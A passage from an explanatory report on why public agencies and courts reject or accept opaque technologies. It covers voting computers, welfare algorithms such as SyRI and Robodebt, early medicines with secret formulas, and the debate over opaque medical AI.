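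The Dutch government also considered machines that would only count paper ballots. *MKBA Elektronisch stemmen tellen* (Van Doorn, Dümmer and colleagues, 2025), a study it commissioned, called such a machine a "black box" compared with a count that citizens can watch. After reading how hand counting works, 76 percent of a citizens' panel had much or some trust in it, but only 53 percent said the same of machine counting. The study advised against the machines for the time being, also because they would cost far more than they saved in most places. In November 2026, the government announced plans for a smaller paper ballot in 2029, which will be quicker to count (Rijksoverheid, *Wetsvoorstel nieuw stembiljet in consultatie*, 2026).

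### The United States: machines with paper

American states bought many paperless voting computers after the disputed presidential election of 2000, in which Florida's punch-card ballots had been hard to interpret. Computer scientists soon found serious security flaws in the machines. In 2006, about 18,000 ballots in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no choice for Congress in a race decided by 369 votes. The voters might have overlooked the race on a badly designed screen, or the machines might have lost their votes. Investigators found no fault in the software that would explain it, but there were no paper ballots to settle the question. Florida passed a law in 2007 replacing most of its paperless machines.

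Florida acted without proof that the machines had failed, so opacity was a large part of the reason there. Across the country, security was at least as important, especially after Russian hackers targeted American election systems in 2016. By 2009 more than half the states required a paper record, according to Jacobs and Pieters. In 2026 nearly all American votes leave one, with Louisiana the main exception. States kept computers for counting votes and helping people mark their ballots, but added paper records that people could check.

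A paper record is useful only if people look at it. In 2019, Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a mock election with machines that secretly changed one choice on every printed ballot. Without prompting, only about 40 percent of participants looked over the printout, and about 7 percent told a poll worker that something was wrong. Some American machines print the vote both as a readable summary and as a QR code, a square pattern that the scanner counts. In 2024, Georgia's legislature voted to stop counting votes from QR codes by July 2026. It objected to lay opacity, since voters could check the summary but not the code.

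### India and Brazil: distrust of paper

India also added a paper record to its voting machines. In 2010 a team including Gonggrijp and the Indian engineer Hari Prasad showed how to tamper with an Indian voting machine. Three years later the Supreme Court ordered the Election Commission to introduce paper slips in stages. The voter now sees a slip with her candidate's name and symbol behind a window for seven seconds before it drops into a sealed box.

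Officials normally count the slips from only five machines in each state assembly constituency. With roughly 4,100 constituencies and about a million polling stations, that is around 2 percent of the machines. In 2024 campaigners asked the Supreme Court to bring back paper ballots, or at least order a full count of the slips. The court refused both requests on 26 April. The judges saw no evidence of manipulation, and pointed out that the machines slow down gangs who seize a polling station, because they accept only about four votes a minute. When the campaigners' lawyer mentioned Germany, Justice Dipankar Datta replied that his home state, West Bengal, had more people than Germany.

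The court did add some safeguards. A losing candidate who came second or third can pay to have engineers check the memory of 5 percent of the machines in a constituency, and gets the money back if the engineers find tampering. India was still using machines with paper slips in 2026, and the machines' source code remains secret. The slips give voters some of what the German judges demanded, though officials leave most of them uncounted. India added the slips both because the machines were insecure and because ordinary voters could not understand how they worked, but neither reason persuaded the court to end the use of the machines.

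Of these countries, only Brazil kept a machine about as opaque to its voters as the German one. It introduced voting computers in 1996, partly to stop fraud in counting paper ballots, which had also been hard for people with little schooling to fill in. The economist Thomas Fujiwara found that the computers, which show a photograph of the candidate, cut the share of invalid votes by more than ten percentage points.

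Brazil has made its voting machines less secret, but a voter still cannot check that the machine recorded her own vote. Political parties can inspect the source code, and each polling station posts its machine's totals so that anyone can add them up. On election day, officials also test randomly chosen machines by running a mock vote with a known result. In 2012, during an official test, researchers led by Diego Aranha found that they could reconstruct the order of the votes in a machine, which might reveal who had cast each one. The authorities fixed the flaw and kept using the machines.

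Brazil's Congress has passed laws requiring printed votes, but the Supreme Federal Court blocked them, mainly because it feared for ballot secrecy. An official clearing a paper jam, for example, might see someone's vote. In August 2021 a constitutional amendment to require printing won 229 votes to 218 in the lower house, but it needed 308 to pass. By then President Jair Bolsonaro was demanding paper records while making unfounded claims of fraud, so many politicians saw the proposal as an attack on elections. The machines were still paperless in 2026.

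The reputation of paper ballots explains part of the difference between the countries. German judges compared the computers with paper ballots, which almost everyone in Germany trusted. In Brazil and India, paper ballots had a history of fraud, and many people thought voting machines were less prone to it, even if they could not check them.

### Verifying a count with mathematics

Cryptography, the mathematics of protecting information, can also let everyone verify an election's total without seeing how anyone else voted. One method that Jacobs and Pieters describe, homomorphic encryption, adds up the votes without decrypting them individually.

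In a toy version with three voters, a yes counts as 2 and a no as 1, and each voter multiplies her vote by a secret number.

| Voter | Vote | Secret number | Published number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes (2) | 7 | 14 |
| Ben | No (1) | 5 | 5 |
| Carla | Yes (2) | 3 | 6 |

Anyone can multiply the published numbers and get 420. The election's trustees, acting together, reveal only the product of the three secret numbers, which is 105. Dividing 420 by 105 gives 4, or 2 × 2, so there were two yes votes. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that outsiders cannot guess the secret ones. They also require a proof that each published number hides a single valid vote, because otherwise Ben could enter 1,024 and cast ten yes votes.

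Anna can find her 14 on the public list, but she also needs to know that the machine encrypted a yes. The cryptographer Josh Benaloh proposed a test for this. The machine prints the encrypted vote before Anna decides whether to cast it or test it. If she tests it, the machine must reveal the secret number, and she can confirm that 14 is 7 × 2. The tested ballot doesn't count, so she votes again. If a machine altered one vote in 100 and 300 voters tested it at random, they would have about a 95 percent chance of catching it.

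The Dutch tried a simpler system for elections to regional water boards in 2004, when 120,000 people voted online. Before the election, the organisers published a table with a scrambled code for every vote that each anonymous voter could cast. Afterwards they published the votes received. Anyone could scramble these in the same way, look them up in the table and repeat the count. Radboud University did this and confirmed the results. Voters could also check their own votes, but this let them prove to a vote buyer or a bullying relative how they had voted. Although anyone could verify the count, plans to vote online again in the 2008 water board elections fell through after investigators reported security problems.

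Cryptographic methods answer one of the German court's objections to official testing, because they check the actual votes instead of testing a sample machine months earlier. They may still fail the requirement that people can check the result without expert knowledge. Anna can see that her number is on the list, but she needs a mathematician to explain why the list proves the total is right. Defenders could reply that she may choose any mathematician she likes, including one from the losing party, whereas the Nedap machines had a single official tester. The judges seem unlikely to accept this, since they gave little weight to publishing source code for independent specialists to read. But they expressly left open whether other technical methods might be acceptable. A system that combined cryptography with a paper record would be much safer legally.

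### Is it reasonable to expect voters to check?

The German interior ministry told the court that the complainants had "overstretched" the principle of public elections. It argued that public observation was only one safeguard among many, and that nobody could follow every technical detail. When the Bundestag rejected the original objections, it argued more broadly that people may presume a modern technology works if experts have tested it. Kroll's example of aviation supports this, since flying is very safe even though passengers cannot inspect an aircraft's software. Even a paper election requires trust, because a citizen can watch the count in only one of tens of thousands of polling stations.

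Failures are harder to detect in elections than in aviation. Everyone can see when an aircraft crashes, and investigators can compare its record with its design. But because ballots are secret, nobody has a list of how people really voted, so officials can't check whether a paperless machine counted the real votes correctly. They can test it with mock votes, as Brazil does, but they have to assume that it treats real votes the same way.

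An election must also convince the people who lost it. Passengers and airlines both want the aircraft to land safely, but the ministry that approves a voting machine belongs to a government that may be trying to keep power. Duenas-Cid notes that elections come under intense political scrutiny for this reason. The German judges wanted a process that would let people refute unjustified suspicion as well as discover fraud. Losers who distrust the government have little reason to accept its approval of a machine, but they can send their own observers to watch paper ballots being counted.

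Paper ballots do not always convince the losing side. Georgia counted about five million presidential ballots by hand in November 2020 and confirmed that Joe Biden had won the state, yet many supporters of Donald Trump still believed that the election had been stolen through voting machines. Brazil's paperless voting did not prevent mistrust either. After Bolsonaro narrowly lost in 2022, his party asked the country's electoral court to throw out the votes from older machines. The court refused and fined the party, but it had no paper ballots to count.

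Paper ballots are more useful to losing parties with a specific complaint. In Germany's 2025 election, a new party called the BSW fell just short of the 5 percent it needed to enter parliament. Corrections to local results then cut its shortfall from about 13,400 votes to about 9,500. The party still demanded a full recount, which would have been of little use if the votes had existed only in the memory of a Nedap machine.

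## How often is opacity the reason a public agency drops an algorithm?

Public agencies rarely give opacity as their reason for dropping an algorithm. When they give a reason at all, they more often say that the algorithm did not work or caused harm. A few courts have objected to opacity itself, as the German judges did with voting computers. Most of those courts also had other objections, and their rulings did not always end the system's use.

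### Two counts of cancelled systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. They searched news reports and official documents, asked experts in each country for examples, and recorded every factor that seemed to contribute to each decision.

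| Factor in the decision | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
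| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

The numbers add up to 147, so the average system had more than two factors against it. Opacity was not a category, so the table cannot show how often it mattered. The table also mixes reasons for stopping a system with ways of getting it stopped. Doubt about effectiveness is a reason, but a lawsuit or a newspaper investigation can be about any problem, including opacity. In some of the lawsuits, the plaintiffs argued that a system denied people due process, which often means that they could not find out why it had decided against them.

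Legal action was also a broad category. In nine of the 19 cases, a city council had voted to ban facial recognition or predictive policing. Of the 61 decisions overall, 18 were bans or moratoriums that came before any known use, and only 31 concerned systems already in service.

In about half of the cases in the table, officials doubted whether the system worked, which makes this the most common factor. Systems probably performed badly more often than that, since critics and journalists often complained of errors as well. But opacity may still have mattered, since officials may lose confidence in a system partly because nobody can tell them how it works.

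Johnson and colleagues studied 40 contested cases, in which 24 systems were abandoned, most of them by the owner's choice. Relatively few of the owners who made that choice explained it in public, and those who did often cited harm. Abandonment took much longer, often several years, when a court or regulator had to force the owner to stop.

### How opacity keeps a system in use

The same study found that opacity often kept a system in use longer, because people cannot campaign against an algorithm they have never heard of. Pittsburgh tested a predictive policing program for more than a year before a public report revealed it. In Oregon, a program that predicted child maltreatment had been running as a pilot for four years when the Associated Press wrote about it. Two weeks later, the state decided to drop it.

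Missouri, by contrast, announced its plans for an algorithm to allocate home care before using it. Legal aid groups and researchers worked with home-care nurses, who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients, to estimate how the algorithm would affect those patients. Johnson and colleagues cite Missouri as an example of how early notice can lead an agency to drop an algorithm before it hurts anyone.

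Critics also need access to a system to test it. Independent audits were among the most effective ways of getting an algorithm dropped, but auditors often could not run the program or obtain realistic data. Jordan's government, for instance, refused to release the poverty indicators that its algorithm used to distribute cash aid, and the algorithm was still in use when the study appeared. Redden and colleagues likewise found that the public often learned of a system only from the press. Of the 31 systems that agencies used and then cancelled, 17 had attracted critical or investigative coverage.

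Secrecy plausibly kept these systems in use, but the comparisons don't prove it. An agency that announces its plans early may also be more willing to listen to objections, and its plans are easier to drop than a working system that other procedures depend on. If secrecy did protect the systems, that would be evidence against the prediction that people will reject whatever they cannot understand. Both counts probably miss the most secret systems, because researchers cannot record the cancellation of a program that nobody outside the agency knew about.

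### SyRI, the Dutch fraud detector

The clearest case of a court objecting to a welfare algorithm's opacity concerned SyRI (from the Dutch for "system risk indication"), which the Dutch government used to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. A law in force since 2014 let public bodies combine 17 categories of data about an area's residents, including their work, taxes, property, housing and debts.

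The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes what the government disclosed about SyRI's method. The system awarded points for each sign of possible fraud, with more points for less likely signs, and compared the total with a cut-off. One sign might be that someone claimed social assistance as a single person but a healthcare allowance as part of a married couple. If this mismatch earned 30 points, renting several garages earned 15, and the cut-off was 40, an analyst would look at anyone with both signs and might issue a "risk report" marking the person as worth investigating.

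The government kept the real signs, points and cut-off secret, as well as the data used in each project. It argued that people would change their behaviour if they knew what it was looking for. It did not tell people that they were the subject of a risk report, which could stay on file for two years, although they could ask to see the register. It told the judges that SyRI was a simple decision tree without any machine learning. The judges replied that they could not check this because the government had not given them the information they needed.

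On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the law violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Governments may interfere with it if they have a good enough reason and strike a fair balance. The judges agreed that fighting fraud was a good enough reason, but found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to show that the balance was fair. People could not defend themselves against a risk report without knowing how SyRI had produced it, and no one could check whether the system unfairly singled out poor people or immigrants. This was a real possibility because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

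The government said that inspectors had validated the risk models, but that did not help because the law provided no insight into the validation either. A drug regulator can at least examine the clinical trials.

No judge found that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. Johnson and colleagues describe it as having falsely predicted fraud by thousands of low-income residents, but that description fits a separate scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. So opacity was the main ground for the ruling, but the judges also objected to the amount of data, writing that it was hard to think of any personal data that SyRI could not use, and to the lack of an independent review before each project. They added that other legal safeguards might have made up for the missing insight into the model. The court might therefore still have rejected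 a published points table that drew on the same 17 categories of data, and accepted a secret one that used less data and was independently reviewed.

The court declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect, but it refused to order the government to disclose the risk models. According to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, the government did not appeal, and Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the case. But in 2022 the journalism group Lighthouse Reports found that Dutch authorities had quietly kept using a slightly adapted version in some poor neighbourhoods. In 2024 parliament passed a wider law, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI", on data sharing between agencies.

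### Houston's teacher scores

From 2011, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly with an algorithm that the district itself could not examine. The software company SAS used a program called EVAAS to score teachers by how much their students' test results improved, compared with the Texas average. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the last step simply divided a teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of the score's uncertainty. A result of 2 or more put the teacher in the top category, and a result below −2 in the bottom one.

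If a teacher's students gained 3 points more than expected, dividing that by a standard error of 1.2 would give 2.5, which is in the top category. With a standard error of 2, the result would be 1.5, one category lower. The teacher could do this division but could not find out how SAS had calculated the extra gain or the standard error, because SAS treated its code as a trade secret.

In 2012 the district made insufficient growth in value-added data a reason not to renew a teacher's contract, and it aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. But it never checked the scores it received from SAS or paid anyone else to. It conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert witness could not reproduce the scores either, despite having much better access to the code than any teacher did. If someone found a mistake, the district would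 not promptly correct it, because changing one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for everyone and could change other teachers' scores.

The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In May 2017 the judge refused to dismiss their claim that the district had denied them due process. A teacher who may be fired has a right to reasons detailed enough to reveal any errors, and nobody could find errors in a secret calculation. The judge cited the case of Eric Loomis, who had lost a similar argument over his secret risk score, but noted that the score had not determined Loomis's sentence.

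The judge did dismiss the teachers' argument that the scores measured teaching too poorly for any rational employer to use them, because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. The teachers' complaint about opacity therefore survived after their complaint about accuracy failed, the opposite of what happened with the polygraph in court. The judge also suggested that the right response to such a conflict was to overturn the district's policy and leave the company's trade secrets intact.

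The district settled in October 2017, before trial. According to AFT, the national teachers' union, it agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher for as long as the teacher cannot independently test or challenge the score. This is an unusually pure example of a restriction based on opacity, because it would not apply to a score that teachers could check. But Houston had already stopped using EVAAS. The district dropped its contract with SAS in 2016 and was not using any value-added model when the judge ruled.

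Besides objecting to the secrecy, the teachers thought the scores were unfair to some groups of teachers, including those who taught English-language learners or high achievers, Education Week (2017) reported. Tennessee and North Carolina kept using versions of the same SAS model, so its opacity was not enough to end its use everywhere. Teachers whose jobs do not depend on the score may have no grounds for a due process claim.

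### Home care in Idaho and Arkansas

Idaho's case was about opacity at first and about errors by the end. The state pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of an institution. An assessor recorded each person's needs, and a program called the budget tool used them to calculate a budget. In July 2011 the state cut many people's budgets. When they asked why, the health department told them the reasons were trade secrets, according to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented them.

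The secret calculation was a series of additions and subtractions that anyone could have followed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives one woman's calculation as an example. Like everyone's, it started from a fixed amount, which in her case was $24,476.75. The tool subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94 before further adjustments for her other needs.

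A court injunction forced the state to disclose the formulas, which let the lawyers investigate where the amounts came from. The department had started with records from 3,512 participants, dating from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong, then lost many more to unmatched identity numbers and missing information. One record gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original number, and one region of the state was underrepresented among them.

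The department estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 percent of participants too little, or 360 to 540 of roughly 3,600 people. It had never checked how many budgets were too low, and it had not recalculated the amounts each year although it knew it should. Staff used to review disputed budgets by hand and had raised 62 percent of them, but the department had abolished that review.

In March 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, in violation of due process. Opacity had hidden the defects that led to this ruling, but the judge also objected to the opacity itself. The notices did not explain why a budget had fallen, so participants could not appeal effectively. The state also barred participants from using their completed scoring booklets at appeal hearings, because the booklet's publisher feared for its copyright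 and thought people might learn to game the test. Winmill held that the risk of mistakes outweighed these concerns, and that the relevant pages could stay confidential outside the hearing.

The judge let the state keep the budget tool but required it to improve the tool, test it regularly, explain its decisions and find a competent person to help each participant appeal. Under a settlement that the court approved in January 2017, the state agreed to build a new tool, with a target of two years, and to keep paying the earlier, higher budgets until it was ready. *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*, a May 2021 order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, describes how the state missed that target, asked for an extension to 2024 and received a deadline of June 2022. The state missed that deadline too, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work. In November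 2025, ACLU of Idaho reported that the state still had not introduced a fair replacement.

The ruling was meant to repair the algorithm, but in effect it suspended it for most of a decade, probably because building a reliable and understandable one was harder than the state had expected. Participants kept their old budgets, so they had little reason to object to the delay.

Arkansas made similar cuts in 2016, using an algorithm that grouped people by their illnesses and abilities and gave each group a fixed number of hours of home care. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Johnson and colleagues report that nobody in the state could explain such a cut to the person affected. Lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas found mistakes after taking the state to court. The journalist Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that the software handled cerebral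 palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people and reduced hours for most of them.

In May 2018 a state judge struck the algorithm down because the department had not properly told people that an algorithm would now set their hours, not because of those mistakes. State agencies must announce a new rule and let the public comment before they adopt it. This is a complaint about opacity only in a limited sense, because it concerns the decision to adopt the system and not how the system works. An equally complex algorithm would have been lawful after a proper announcement. In 2019 Arkansas introduced a replacement that was easier to follow, which allots a number of minutes to each task, such as bathing. It still left some people with less care than they wanted. Three of the people whose care the first algorithm had cut later shared a settlement of $460,000, but hundreds of others received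 nothing.

### BOSCO: disclosure without abandonment

Spanish courts ordered the government to disclose a secret welfare program but left it in use, the reverse of the Dutch court's decision. The program, BOSCO, checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. According to FSFE (2026), a group that promotes free software, Spain introduced the discount in 2009 for an estimated five million households. After a court ruling in 2016 led to stricter rules, everyone who already received the discount had to register again by the end of 2018, and BOSCO reassessed them.

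Civio, a Spanish organisation that investigates public bodies, asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018, but the ministry refused. The national transparency council partly upheld Civio's complaint in February 2019 but agreed that the code was intellectual property, as Spain's supreme court recounted when it took up the case (Tribunal Supremo, 2024). Lower courts agreed and also raised concerns about security.

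On 11 September 2025, the Tribunal Supremo weighed these interests differently and ordered the ministry to hand over the code (*Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). Civio (2025) reports that the judges treated access to public information as a constitutional right that intellectual property and national security do not always override.

Civio had asked only to see the program, so the judges did not have to decide whether BOSCO should continue. Disclosure is also more useful here than it would be for a neural network. BOSCO applies rules that are already in the law, so a programmer can compare the code with the law and find any difference. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) uses the case to argue more broadly that any program settling in advance how an agency will decide functions as a regulation, and that governments should have to publish it as they publish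 regulations. The Arkansas judge had reasoned similarly about an algorithm adopted without public notice.

In the seven years between the request and the ruling, there was another reason to worry about BOSCO besides its secrecy. Civio had found, without the code, that the program was refusing the discount to some people who were entitled to it, such as certain widowed pensioners. Such a defect gives an agency a reason to correct its program, but not much of a reason to go back to checking millions of households by hand, which probably helps explain why nobody seriously proposed abandoning BOSCO.

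### Robodebt: a simple rule that was wrong

The Australian welfare algorithm that people called Robodebt was the most damaging of the period and also one of the simplest. From 2016, the government compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported with their yearly income in tax records. Where the two disagreed, the system divided the yearly income evenly among the year's 26 fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned in each.

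Suppose Mia earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, from July to December, then lost her job and claimed unemployment benefit for the next 13, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. The system averaged her A$26,000 income over the whole year, which put her earnings at A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was unemployed. It then generated a demand that she repay benefits she had been fully entitled to, unless she could find old payslips to prove the calculation wrong.

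Anyone who saw this calculation written out could spot the mistake. But the government explained it poorly to recipients, according to *Automated States* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023). Printouts of debt calculations were full of acronyms because officials had designed them for their own use, and even appeals tribunal members struggled to read them. By comparison, case officers in a Swedish student support programme explained discrepancies and let students correct wrong information immediately.

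Appeals did little to stop Robodebt either, correcting only 0.05 percent of the debts. When the tribunal ruled against a debt, the government did not appeal, which kept the question of the system's legality out of the courts whose rulings would have bound it in other cases. This secrecy probably did more to prolong Robodebt than any difficulty in understanding the arithmetic.

Robodebt ended because it was unlawful. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it could not base a debt on averaged income alone, and in 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million. It had run the system for nearly four years, although Redden and colleagues note that reviews, journalists and campaigners had made the harm clear long before it ended. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

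Lay opacity was a cover here, in the sense used for the parking permit program. If every letter had shown the division by 26, many more recipients would have seen at once what was wrong, and the system would probably have ended sooner. Greater clarity could not have saved it, because the rule itself was defective.

Australia restricted another automated benefit system in 2025. The employment department stopped cancelling jobseekers' payments under its compliance system, pausing the practice because it could not be sure that the system was following the law. In August the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the government had unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments. A 2022 change in the law required officials to consider each person's circumstances, but they had acted on the system's results without doing so. The department's uncertainty about its own software was a kind of opacity, and it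 led to the pause before anyone had counted the mistakes. But the uncertainty mattered because of the suspicion that there were mistakes.

### Smart Check: a readable model that failed

Amsterdam tried to avoid all these problems with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. Its job was similar to SyRI's, but the city set out to make it fair and easy to inspect. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reported on it in June 2025, after the city gave the reporters unusually full access to the model and its test results.

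The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", the same readable type of model that Rich Caruana and colleagues had used for pneumonia. The model used 15 factors, such as whether someone had applied for benefits before, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city also consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients. The council members opposed the project even though they could find out how the model worked. They objected to treating applicants as potential suspects, which a clearer model would not have changed.

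Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers gave different weights to some of the past cases it learned from, and the gap nearly disappeared. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than the caseworkers did, but was no better at finding applications with problems.

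The city ended the project in November 2023 and left the choice of applications to its caseworkers. Smart Check's results would have been just as bad if the model had been opaque but otherwise the same, so opacity played no part in the decision. Readability may even have led the city to drop the model sooner. Amsterdam had promised to measure bias and publish the findings, so poor results were hard to ignore. SyRI's operators had made no such promise, and their system and its precursors ran for more than a decade before a court stopped them.

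## Which opaque technologies have been accepted, and on what terms?

Doctors, banks and mathematicians have accepted technologies they could not explain, usually because they could check the results another way.

### Drugs that nobody could explain

General anaesthesia dates from 1846, when William Morton gave a surgical patient ether in Boston. Surgeons took it up quickly although nobody knew how it worked, and researchers still do not fully understand how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. The main effect was obvious without a trial, because patients who would have screamed lay still. Doctors could also compare the risks by counting deaths. In *The Elasticity of Demand With Respect to Product Failures*, Troesken (2010) cites figures from the 1890s of one death per 15,000 patients for ether and one per 3,000 for chloroform, so doctors could tell that ether was safer without knowing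 how either drug worked.

The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania, but mania also subsides by itself, so a doctor could easily credit the drug with a natural recovery. Better evidence came in 1970, when Poul Christian Baastrup, Mogens Schou and colleagues in Denmark published a trial with 84 women who were already taking lithium. They randomly assigned the women to stay on lithium or switch to dummy pills, without telling them which they were getting. Within five months, 21 of the 39 women on dummy pills had relapsed, and none of the 45 on lithium had. Because the women were assigned at random, lithium was the only plausible reason for so large a difference. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved lithium for mania the same year, though how it works is still uncertain.

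Aspirin was on sale for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. (Zittrain's later date of 1995 refers to a more detailed explanation.)

Since 1962, American law has required drug makers to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug works, but not to show how. If the mechanism is unknown, they must say so on the label. The FDA approves a drug only for particular uses, and doctors who prescribe lithium monitor its level in the blood, because slightly too much is poisonous.

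### Remedies that somebody refused to explain

The patent medicines of the same period were opaque because their makers kept the formulas secret. *Patent Medicine and Addiction in America* defines them as products with secret formulas that makers advertised and sold directly to the public. Few had patents, since a patent would have meant publishing the formula.

Some of these secret formulas were dangerous. Troesken cites a report that Kopp's Baby's Friend, a teething medicine containing opium, led to the deaths of ten children in three years. Others were merely fraudulent. A state chemist found only washing soda in a catarrh powder that sold for a dollar a box, according to *Secret Remedies and Branded Products—IV* (1908), an article in the British journal *The Hospital*.

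AIHP's *Drug advertising pre and post Pure Food and Drug Act* describes how medical journals warned doctors against patent medicines and supported legislation. But the profession did not object to all secrecy equally. *Multiplying Licensing Boards*, from a journal of the period, called secret nostrums a menace but attacked a bill against them because it would also have affected branded products that doctors prescribed.

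The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 required labels to state the quantity of alcohol, morphine, opium, cocaine, heroin, cannabis, acetanilide (a headache drug) and a few other substances, according to the text quoted by ProCon. Makers could keep the rest of the formula secret.

Total sales do not seem to have collapsed. Troesken estimates that Americans spent $12.69 per head on patent medicines in 1889, $26.07 in 1919 and $44.89 in 1939, all in 2009 dollars. Spending grew by about 5 percent a year between 1860 and 1889 and by about half that rate over the next fifty years. The Act may have contributed to the slowdown, but Troesken dates the slowdown from 1900, six years before the Act. The estimates are too far apart in time to rule out a temporary fall after 1906. The article in *The Hospital* inferred that the trade had "suffered severely", but its evidence was that one company had stopped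 selling the washing soda.

Disclosure had more effect on what the medicines contained. Some makers of widely prescribed fever remedies changed the formula when they would have had to declare acetanilide, according to *Secret Remedies and Branded Products—III* (1908). Of the 1,108 product labels covered in *Habit-Forming Drugs in Proprietary Medicines* (1916), none listed cocaine, and about 6 percent, including those of 28 products for external use, listed opiates. According to Troesken, somewhat under a quarter of patent medicines in 1879 contained drugs such as opium and morphine. The two samples may not be comparable, but they suggest that makers removed ingredients they did not want to name.

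Why did people keep buying? Troesken proposes a simple model in which the patient's estimate of the chance that the next medicine will work is

1 ÷ (k + f),

where k is the patient's medical knowledge, with 1 for complete ignorance, and f is the number of failures the patient has seen. If a cure is worth $500 to an ignorant patient, she will pay up to $250 after one failure and $167 after two. She will still pay a dollar after 499. More knowledge lowers these amounts but never reduces them to zero, so a more informative label would not end the trade. The model assumes this persistence rather than proving it, but it fits the long lives of many useless brands.

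The Act also left makers free to exaggerate. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Act's ban on false statements covered ingredients but not effectiveness, and Congress responded in 1912 with an amendment against false claims, according to AIHP's *Patent Medicines and Drug Laws of the 20th Century*. Some sellers advertised that they complied with the Act. *The Medical Messiahs* (Young, 1967) describes how harmful quack remedies survived the law that many people had expected to end them.

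In the American case, secrecy mattered mainly because it hid opium, alcohol and washing soda. Some European countries objected to the secrecy itself. By 1908, according to *The Hospital*, France prohibited the sale of medicines whose makers had not disclosed their composition, so even a harmless and effective secret remedy would have been illegal. No country seems to have banned medicines just because their mechanism was unknown. Makers could comply with the French law by printing the recipe, but they could not have met a requirement to explain how lithium worked, because nobody knew.

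### London's argument for opaque medical AI

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used the history of such drugs to defend opaque AI in medicine. London argues that we expect explanations from experts partly because some experts can give good ones. A structural engineer, for example, knows enough about loads and materials to explain why a bridge will stand. Medical knowledge is much less complete. Doctors often learn that a treatment works long before anyone knows why, and they adjust it for individual patients using judgments they cannot fully explain.

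Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed that taking more tissue would make cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that they were wrong. London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, careful testing is a better guide than explanation. He argues that regulators should approve an AI system only for the tasks on which it has proved accurate, and test it against current practice in trials that measure what happens to patients. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because it could cause deaths through missed diagnoses.

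One objection is that medical AI often lacks the evidence that justified accepting the drugs. Developers commonly test a model on old records, which shows whether its predictions match past outcomes but not whether patients do better when doctors use it. London also asks for proper trials, so the objection applies more to common practice than to the argument.

A model is also less stable than a drug. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital, whereas a model may depend on how one hospital records its data. Epic, a company that sells medical records software, offered hospitals a secret model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at their hospital. It scored 0.63 at distinguishing patients with sepsis from others, compared with the 0.76 or higher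 that Epic had reported. Guessing would score 0.5. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model. The Michigan team found the problem without reading the formula, which supports London's emphasis on testing, but a single successful test would not have been enough to show that the model worked in every hospital.

Other critics point out that patients benefit from a prediction only if doctors act on it sensibly. A doctor who cannot see why a program suspects cancer may ignore a correct warning or follow a mistaken one, so a slightly less accurate model could lead to better care if doctors understood it. This is plausible, but it depends on whether explanations improve doctors' decisions. An after-the-fact explanation that only approximates the model may make doctors more confident but no more accurate.

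The pneumonia network is the hardest case for London's argument because it had probably learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. London replies that such a prediction is correct for patients who receive the usual care. It would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs that care, because nobody had validated the network for that task. But somebody has to notice the difference between the two tasks, and the researchers did so because a readable model built from similar records displayed the asthma rule.

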